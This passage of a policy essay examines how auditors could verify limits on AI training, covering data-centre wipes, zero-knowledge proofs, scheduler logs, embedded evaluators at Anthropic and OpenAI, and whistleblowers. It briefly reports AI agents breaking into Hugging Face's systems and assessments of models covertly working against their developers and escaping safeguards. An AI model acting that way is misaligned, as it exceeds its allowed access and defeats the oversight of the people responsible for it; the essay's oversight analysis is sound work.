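Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. In an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification, wiping a whole rack took about 24 hours. An informal reading of the results suggests that more than 100 terabytes remained unwiped, mostly spare drive capacity that the computer can't normally reach. That would be enough to store at least five copies of the training state of a trillion-parameter model.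 An operator could avoid the problem by keeping the drives outside the pods, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

Even a 43-minute wipe is too long to repeat every hour, because the rack would spend most of its time being wiped. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for either wipes every few minutes, proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or replay that cuts the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. The 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues report is about 0.5% of the most a token could carry, so if the essay measures capacity in the same way, replay has to improve about 50-fold. Exact replay could achieve that, which makes it the most promising of the three at present.

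### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince the auditor that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. For example, the operator could prove that the model with a certain hash produced a given answer to a given query, while keeping the model's weights secret. Formally, both sides know a calculation *C*, an input *x* and an output *y*, and the operator proves that it knows private data *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

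The operator would produce the proofs on its own machines, so no rival's hardware would process its data. This would combine the main advantages of the two kinds of replay. But most current systems hide only the weights, and the auditor has to know the model's architecture.

The usual objection is that proofs take too long to compute. In one set of informal experiments on very small models, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as calculating it. According to Cankaya, zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. The calculation itself should take the chip a fraction of a second, so the proof took perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 times as long. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the experiments on small models reproduced the chip's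 rounding exactly, which is much more work.

Cankaya argues that sampling keeps the computation needed for proofs manageable. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 100 chips dedicated to producing proofs could check about 11,000 queries a day at zkLLM's speed. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's queries, roughly the work of 56 chips, broke the rules. If zkLLM's trend continued, each proof would take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger.

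Sampling also helps when proofs take a million times as much compute as the work they verify, but how much it helps is disputed. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs could prove one token in a billion, so it could expect to falsify about a billion tokens before the auditor caught it. At a few bytes each, these would carry a few gigabytes of hidden data, which sounds harmless.

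Critics of this calculation point out that each token depends on all the text before it. If the proof must also cover 10,000 earlier tokens, it could take 10,000 times more computation. The operator could avoid this by committing in advance to hashes of the intermediate values that the model stores for each earlier token, and proving only the latest step. But a false step could then hide data in the stored values as well as in the token. If these values take up about 30 kilobytes per step, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes between racks.

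Thirty terabytes is about 1,100 of the compressed updates in the bandwidth example. With 72 chips per rack, the example campus would have about 1,400 racks, so the leak would provide less than one update per rack. That makes the leak look tolerable, but the estimate is as informal as the rest of the argument, and a cheat might find a better use for the data.

Proof systems can also contain mistakes. Researchers have found flaws in earlier ones that would have let someone prove a false statement undetected. Systems that don't reproduce the chip's exact rounding also leave room for a leak, because their results differ slightly from the real output. The same informal experiments put this leak at about 0.3 bits per token, three times what Cankaya and colleagues expect from ordinary replay.

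Proving a whole training run is more ambitious. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this is practical even for the largest models, contrary to the common view. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months and would add less than 10% to the cost of training. They also list thirteen open problems, so this is a research programme, and a treaty could not rely on it soon.

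### Cables and buildings missing from the list

All of these methods depend on the auditor knowing where the boundary is. The recorded hashes would be almost useless if a cable bypassed the gateway or a visitor could walk out with a hard drive. Radio signals and power lines can also carry data. Cankaya thinks the auditor could keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second but could not eliminate them.

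At one kilobit a second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the facility would take about 250 years, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. The boundary would therefore stop an operator from moving a secret model elsewhere, but the operator could still train it inside, ask it questions there and send out short answers. Cankaya and colleagues accept this risk and rely on other checks of how chip time is used to address it.

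The auditor also needs a complete list of buildings, which no gateway can provide. An operator could train a model in an undeclared second building and still answer every challenge about the first one honestly.

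## Following the developer instead of the building

A developer that trains a model in an undeclared building still has to pay for the chips, assign engineers and use the resulting model. Its accountants, managers and engineers will each know some of this, so an auditor who studies the company may learn of the run before finding the building. On this view, an audit should cover a developer rather than a building, and the auditor should follow that developer's work to any chips it uses, whoever owns them.

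AI developers often share data centres and use more than one. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its data on who uses AI chips. An auditor who had to account for every chip in such a building might have to examine the work of several competitors, and would still miss whatever each of them did elsewhere. An auditor examining only Anthropic could ignore the other tenants.

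The most useful record is probably the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. It shows who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. On the example campus, the auditor could use the log to look up what the other 40,000 chips were doing, without needing meters, hashes or replays. Invoices would reveal rented chips at other sites, and research plans would show which models the developer intended to train. The developer controls all these records and could falsify them, but it would have to keep the log, invoices and plans consistent with one another and with what its employees remember.

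### How much compute goes into other work

The final training runs of released models may account for only a small part of a developer's research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, showed a similar pattern in the compute spending they disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

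| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI estimate comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which took the company's total compute expenses from outside reports. Epoch AI then estimated what the final training runs for models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025 would have cost on rented chips. The release period starts a quarter later than the spending period because developers pay for a model's compute some months before they release it. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all of its compute spending.

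For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu calculated the cost of each final run as

FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training. The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

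More recent figures are totals that don't separate final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI reported a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, and OpenAI's commitments for compute of all kinds in 2026 come to about $50 billion.

Suppose the developer on the example campus released one model in a year, and the model's final run took 9.6% of the developer's research chip-hours. The declared run used 129.6 million chip-hours, so the developer's research would have used about 1.35 billion in total. The campus can supply only 876 million in a year. Even if all of those went to the developer's research, more than a third of that research would have taken place elsewhere, and a complete account of the campus would not include it.

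The other work could consist of thousands of small experiments rather than a hidden large model, and neither the European Commission nor Erben and colleagues would count those experiments towards any model's total. An auditor can't tell which it is from the budget. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, or 0.3% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research in 2024. An accountant could easily overlook that amount, but a job that occupied 3,200 chips for 90 days would be hard to miss in a scheduler log that hadn't been falsified.

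### METR's access at Anthropic

Nobody outside a leading developer has a general right to read its scheduler logs, but two developers have started letting outsiders work in their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

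*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law. They are one of its five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the whole field. A limit on self-improvement would apply to a company's entire research effort, so auditors could not verify compliance from evidence about one training run alone.

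Anthropic's most advanced arrangement is with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

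Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it. METR must keep the team separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports these terms.

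Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two have agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a removal goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
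- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

The exclusions Anthropic has described don't mention compute records or other training runs, so METR's team may be able to see them if the company's own risk teams can. METR may not be able to publish them, because Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. If METR learned of a large unreported run, it might be able to discuss the risk publicly but not the number of chips. METR's job is to assess risk, and the published terms don't include compiling a complete list of runs.

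### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four research organisations.

| Assessor | Question | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour |
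| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did existing tests miss? | Checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about faults during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

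Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow with about eight weeks in early 2027. METR may carry out a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but METR and OpenAI haven't yet agreed on its scope.

The rights to publish vary too. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a cut only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes many of the terms. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

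*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the general approach that OpenAI had already set out in September. One of its principles was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Even so, Apollo's terms improve on the arrangement in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on the GPT-5.6 Sol model (METR, 2026).

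None of the published terms gives an assessor a right to OpenAI's compute records or to runs outside the agreed question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the materials, which covers checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. The list doesn't include budgets or scheduler logs, though it may be incomplete. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. METR's first assessment covers a single run. Goodfire will monitor training runs and might find one that nobody else knew about, but its terms are too vague to tell how likely that is.

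### Is this employee-level access?

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and decides which employees they can talk to. METR had called in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the METR assessment is narrower in scope than METR proposed.

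Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both restrictions. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

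OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

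Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor may need a lot of sensitive material to judge how one model behaves, and Apollo and METR appear to be getting much of it. An employee's access is different because it allows them to come across things they weren't looking for. For an auditor who wants to know whether the developer has trained another model, the chance of such discoveries matters more than deep access to the declared one.

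Wide access also gives auditors a lot to read. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit later investigated, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor with a year of scheduler logs and messages from a leading developer would have the same problem and need employees to explain where to look.

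### Interviews and whistleblowers

Von Arx says that interviews "help you find your blind spots". The evaluator METR interviewed key employees for its 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, and also drew on internal documents and written answers.

To look for undeclared runs, an auditor could ask people in different jobs about the same few months. Network engineers would know which clusters were busy, finance staff would know which cloud providers had sent bills, and researchers would know what they had trained. The network team might remember a cluster running at full capacity in March for reasons no researcher can explain. Such a discrepancy doesn't prove that an undeclared run took place, but it can help the auditor decide which logs to request.

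Baker and colleagues regard methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes, as a largely independent addition to security features in chips and separate monitoring devices. A government that learned to fool the sensors would still have to keep its engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues also want guardrails against abuse for all forms of verification. Interviews need such guardrails because an inspector could use them to ask about trade secrets or put pressure on individuals.

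The chance that somebody reports a hidden run depends on how many people know about it, and the formula for sampling chips applies again. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. With ten people, it falls to 18%. A very large run probably needs many technicians because hardware fails so often, whereas a run on 3,200 chips might need only a small team. The formula overstates the chance of a report from a secret project, because managers would choose people they trusted and the whole team would face the same threats and rewards. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no run took place.

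Employees also need to believe that they can talk safely. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi warns, they could discourage others. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, despite Altman's public promise.

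Even when an employee does talk, Apollo's terms prevent it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions a second large model. To confirm this independently, Apollo would need records of a run outside the models and periods it has agreed to examine. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. That would alert a regulator, but the regulator would need its own powers to investigate further. With a protected channel, the engineer could tell the regulator directly.

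### Levels of assurance

An organisation-wide audit can consist of a few interviews or of permanent access to every system, so its breadth is a poor guide to how far to trust the result. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and proposed a scale for this trust with four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels run from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models.

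OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the bottom of this scale, since they last weeks or months and cover agreed questions. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but it depends largely on systems that Anthropic runs. That access may be enough to find mistakes, or risks that the company has underestimated. An auditor would need something near the top level to rule out a training run that the company is deliberately hiding, because the company would falsify its own records.

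### When the developer or its government refuses

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. Unless a law requires the access, a developer can refuse to renew an agreement when an evaluator asks about a cluster it doesn't want examined. The companies most willing to admit outsiders may also be those with the least to hide.

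In a later issue, thezvi argues that the promises of employee-like access have not been fully kept, partly because even a developer with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect.

A developer could also move the work outside the organisation that the auditor is following. A subsidiary, a business partner or a government laboratory could train the model with its own chips, scheduler and staff. The auditor would have to know that the other organisation was involved and have the right to examine it. The developer's payments and staff transfers might reveal the arrangement, but not if a government paid for the training and recruited the engineers directly.

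This approach is weakest when a state and a company conceal a run together. The state can classify the project, supply chips that never appear in the company's accounts and prosecute employees who talk. An evaluator inside the company's civilian offices might see nothing unusual. Whistleblower protections would help little, because the government responsible for enforcing them would be helping to hide the run.

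## How much training each scope could miss

A run that a state and a company hide together matters to an auditor only if it is large enough to break the rule the auditor is enforcing. A falsified log or a power meter that reads slightly low likewise matters only if it hides enough training to break that rule. The case for wider access therefore depends partly on how much training a narrow audit could miss.

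On the example campus, each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second and averages 40% of that, so a thousand chips do about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Each figure in the table is this amount multiplied by the number of chips, in thousands, whose work the audit could miss. The table assumes that all 100,000 chips share one network, so an audit of the cluster covers them all. The sites with 5,000 and 1,000 chips are hypothetical additions to the example.

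| What the auditor covers | What it could miss | Calculation | Missed compute | Multiple of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run's records | Half of the declared run, which the developer left out of its figures | 0.5 × 60 × 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 9.3 |
| The run's chips | The other 40,000 chips | 40 × 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12 |
| The whole cluster | A 5% error on the declared 60,000 chips | 0.05 × 60 × 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 0.93 |
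| The campus | 5,000 chips that the developer rents elsewhere | 5 × 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 |
| All the developer's reported sites | An unreported site with 1,000 chips | 1 × 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 0.31 |

An auditor with only the run's records may not notice that the developer has reported only half the compute used on the run's chips, since even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The missing half could have gone into the declared model or into a second model on the same chips. This auditor also can't see the other 40,000 chips, so the total missed could reach 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the declared run actually used.

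Inspecting the run's chips would expose the false figure but miss the 40,000. Extending the audit to the whole cluster cuts the gap by a factor of 13, the largest reduction in the table. Searching for undeclared sites as well would still miss some training, but how much would depend on the world's stock of chips rather than on this campus. Plan A's most optimistic case leaves 200,000 chips unmonitored worldwide.

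The cluster's result depends heavily on the assumed 5% error. With an error of 5.4%, an auditor could miss a run at the EU threshold, and with 10%, almost two. Nobody has shown that an auditor can get the error down to 5% in a large data centre.

### Gaps that grow or combine

The cluster's gap stays below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP partly because the example lasts only 90 days. A 5% error on 60,000 chips is equivalent to leaving 3,000 chips unmonitored, and those chips would pass the threshold in another week. Over four 90-day periods, they could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

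Repeated audits help if the errors are random. Suppose the auditor's estimate for each period is typically off by 5%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over four periods the errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is only twice that of one period, or about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had hidden the work of 3,000 chips in all four periods would have a shortfall twice that size, which would start to look suspicious. But if the auditor has assumed the wrong utilisation, the errors will all go in the same direction and won't cancel.

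A small site can also reach the EU threshold by training for longer. The 1,000 chips in the table would take about 290 days, so a developer willing to wait that long could use a third of the chips that a 90-day run needs.

Gaps can also add up. The 5% error and the 1,000-chip site each allow less than 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but together they allow 1.2 × 10^25. The developer would have to use both amounts to train one model, for example by starting the training in one place and finishing it in the other. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin for such combinations, and this example suggests that the margin needs to be large.

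### How much a rule can tolerate

Whether a gap of 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP is serious depends on the rule's compute threshold. The gap is just under the EU threshold and about nine times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement. It would be less than 1% of a hypothetical 10^27 FLOP cap meant to restrain only the largest runs.

Such a high cap could make a narrow audit reasonable. The 40,000 undeclared chips would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so an auditor could leave them unexamined for a quarter and still be fairly sure that they hadn't been used to exceed the cap. The auditor would have to check that the developer wasn't combining them with chips at other campuses.

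A halt to all training is much harder to audit because even a very small run would violate it. In practice, the governments would have to decide on the smallest run worth looking for, and the auditor would need methods precise enough to find it. Baker and colleagues warn that auditors who rely on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

Under some rules, it doesn't matter how the 40,000 chips are used. If an agreement limits how many AI chips a country may own, the auditor needs a complete count but doesn't need to know what the chips do. Baker and colleagues point out that this rule would require only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden chips. On the example campus, an accurate chip count would be enough, even if every FLOP in the table went unexplained. The only violation would be the unreported site with 1,000 chips, which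 has the smallest gap in the table.

The rule might also be concerned with who stays near the front of the field. More compute usually produces a better model, so whoever has the most chips is likely to keep the lead even as training gets cheaper for everyone. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement covering only the most capable models of the day may be able to focus on the actors with the most compute. An agreement covering a particular dangerous ability can't focus on those actors alone, because a model with that ability is dangerous whether or not a better one exists.

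### Training with less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

If the yearly factor is *a*, the compute needed for the same capability after *t* years is

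new requirement = old requirement ÷ *a*^*t*.

The rate is very uncertain. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that testing algorithmic efficiency at the largest scales is too expensive to do properly, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The next table therefore shows two hypothetical rates alongside the estimate of three. It starts with a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today and gives the number of chips that could reach it in 90 days.

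| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| Factor of 3 | 3,200 | 1,070 | 360 | 120 |
| Factor of 10 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 | 3 |

The 3,000 chips hidden by a 5% error can't quite train one such model in a quarter today, but at the middle rate they could train eight in a quarter two years from now. To rule out even one such model then, the auditor would have to reduce its error on the declared chips from about 5% to 0.6%, which is far more accurate than today's sensors allow.

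Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If both trends continued for two years, a model at the EU threshold, which costs $14 million to train today, would cost a little under $1 million, leaving even less unexplained spending for an accountant to find.

Progress by a factor of ten is much faster than the estimate, but it isn't absurd to consider. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do fairly early. Developers can also use a better algorithm in their next run without waiting for a new factory or chip.

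But a developer in hiding might not benefit from all this progress. It would have to read about the new methods, steal them or discover them itself, and discovering them may take large experiments. An improvement that works on very large clusters may also help less with a run on a few hundred chips. The table therefore probably overstates what an isolated project could do, though not by much if leading developers continue to publish.

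Lowering the legal threshold every year would keep it tied to the same level of capability. If it were divided by three each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. Erben and colleagues would do this only as a last resort, because the lower threshold could also catch many old models. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would normally rise with the size of the largest runs, which they estimate grows four to five times a year. An error of 3,000 chips would matter less as the threshold rose.

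Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement can permanently prevent a given level of capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences. If governments needed longer, they could restrict chip production or large algorithmic experiments. Both would be costly, but they might keep a gap tolerable for a few more years.

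### Adding up small sites

A developer with too few chips at one site could try using several. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together have as many chips as the example campus. They expect that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each of the 20.

Splitting the run may make it less efficient. Nobody knows by how much at this scale, so Scher and Thiergart use a hypothetical extra cost of 30%. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, this would mean:

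| | One campus | 20 sites, with 30% extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 694 million | 903 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 290 days | 376 days |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

An extra $400 million and three months would deter most companies, but probably not a government that thought the model was important to its security. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a government wouldn't have to combine the sites, because one site with 5,000 chips could finish in 58 days.

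Google's Gemini report describes training large models across several data centres by joining groups of up to 4,096 chips over the company's own network. Public estimates that Scher and Thiergart cite put the number of groups at 12 to 19, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. This is good evidence that a company can split a large run between data centres over a network it controls, but weaker evidence that it could do so with hidden sites, which might have to use slower connections to avoid attention.

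Training over ordinary connections is much further behind, at about 0.1% of a leading model's scale. Slow connections can also make each chip less useful, as limits on traffic between racks do. If 100-chip sites lost no speed by working together, 32 of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If they ran ten times slower, it would take about 320 sites to reach that total in the same time.

Each extra site is another chance of discovery. If the auditor has an independent 5% chance of finding any one site during the run, the chance of finding at least one is

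1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

for 20 sites, and almost certain for 320. The sites' chances wouldn't be fully independent, since one government would hide them all in the same way. On the other hand, finding one site could lead the auditor to the rest, through the network links or the people who installed the chips.

Baker and colleagues agree with Scher and Thiergart that scattered chips count towards a large run and that looking for big buildings won't be enough. Both would follow the chips from the factory, but they differ somewhat in how worried they are. Baker and colleagues expect chip tracking and whistleblower programmes to keep working when a developer splits its training among fairly small clusters. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres could be enough if the technology develops favourably, but they think it more likely that auditors will need to cover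 much more.

Gaming computers are the extreme case. Cryptocurrency miners have already pooled large numbers of them, and chip meters and inspections would be of little use against thousands of machines in people's homes. According to both papers, such a project would probably involve enough people that someone would reveal it. That seems right for a training run near the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a much smaller model, especially after a few years of algorithmic progress.

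### Is a modest hidden run worth the risk?

A developer that could hide 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP might still decide not to. The hidden model would use a twentieth of the compute of the campus's declared run and would probably be much less capable. If discovery could put the developer out of business or bring sanctions on its government, cheating would seem not worth the risk. On this view, an auditor doesn't need to close the small gaps, because no sensible developer would use them.

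The argument can be written as a simple comparison. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected run, *L* the loss if the auditor catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. If a run that is caught brings no gain, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance has to be 50%.

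A narrow audit may have almost no chance of finding work on the other 40,000 chips, and then no realistic penalty will deter that work. Penalties can more easily make up for imprecision in an audit that covers the whole cluster.

Slow runs are easier to deter. Suppose each quarterly audit has a 5% chance of detecting a hidden run. A run on 3,200 chips finishes within one quarter, so it is audited once. A run on 1,000 chips takes 290 days, so it is audited three times, which raises the chance of detection to about 14%. In the example where the loss is nine times the gain, a developer would expect to lose by hiding the slower run but gain by hiding the faster one.

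Auditors can also raise the chance of detection after the event. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that auditors can re-examine them later with better methods. A developer would then have to worry about being caught by the methods available in five years as well as today's. This helps only if a penalty in five years would still hurt the developer, which it might not if the hidden model had already given the developer a large advantage.

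Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of security guarantees, and even cyber or military attacks as penalties countries could impose on each other. The other parties could also stop complying. Most of these penalties would hurt the countries imposing them, and a country that cheats may doubt that others would impose them over 3,000 chips.

The evidence may also be too weak to justify a severe penalty. If honest operators often can't account for 5% of their chip-hours, a 5% shortfall isn't proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing a partial penalty for ambiguous findings, or the full penalty with some probability, so that a country can't build up a large violation from many doubtful ones. Either approach would sometimes penalize honest operators, which could make them reluctant to join.

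The gain from cheating depends on what other developers are allowed to do. If they may openly train models with 10^26 FLOP, a secret model trained with a tenth of that compute offers little, unless its owner wants to avoid a safety test or use forbidden data. Under a halt to training, the same model could be better than anything the cheat's rivals were allowed to build. The deterrence argument is therefore weakest under strict rules, which can't tolerate the fairly large amount of undetected training that lenient rules can.

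A government that believes its rival is already cheating may not make this calculation. It may regard its own hidden run as a precaution and give little weight to the penalty. Better audits could reduce that fear, so it may be worth closing a gap that worries both sides, even if the gap is too small to be useful to a cheater.

### Trials that would settle the matter

Most of this disagreement is about measurable quantities. The most useful test would be an adversarial trial in a working data centre. One team would run the usual mixture of jobs and secretly add training runs on, say, 1%, 3% and 10% of the chips. A second team would audit the data centre without knowing which weeks contained hidden runs. Repeating the trial with each scope would show how much more hidden training an auditor could detect by examining the whole cluster instead of only the declared run's chips.

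The trials would have to include many weeks with no hidden training, so that the researchers could count false alarms. They would also need enough hidden runs to show how often the auditor catches them. If the auditor found all of 29 hidden runs, it could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of runs like them. To be equally confident of catching at least 99%, it would need to find all of 299. To keep the trials from taking decades, the researchers could make the hidden runs short and do several at once in different parts of the building.

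Other measurements would be easier. Several honest operators could run the same declared job and let an auditor try to account for it, which would show whether a 5% error is realistic. A company with its own network could train the same model at one site and then across 20, and publish the difference in cost. Measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scales would be the most expensive, because it requires training large models with outdated methods.

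In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system, as remaining work. They would start with small pilots, perhaps run by volunteer companies, and then hold an international competition or ask intelligence agencies to attack the designs. They would mass-produce the equipment only after that.

Researchers have since tested power sensors on disguised training, but only on individual chips or in simulations. No public trial seems to have tested whether a hostile operator could hide a training run in a working data centre, so the 5% in the table remains a guess.

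## What wider access would expose

An auditor looking for a hidden training run has to examine many machines that are being used legitimately. On the example campus, the 40,000 chips outside the declared run may hold an unreleased model, a bank's queries or a defence ministry's work. An auditor who checks them for a second training run could learn about all three.

A state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may become less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when the information is very sensitive and the check reveals more than the auditor needs. It disappears if the check reveals only what a rival's spies already know.

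### Large secrets and small ones

The table shows how long it would take to leak different secrets from a data centre at one kilobit per second, Cankaya's upper estimate for covert leaks from a physically isolated site. The file sizes are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave | Narrowest audit likely to touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | About 250 years | The run's chips |
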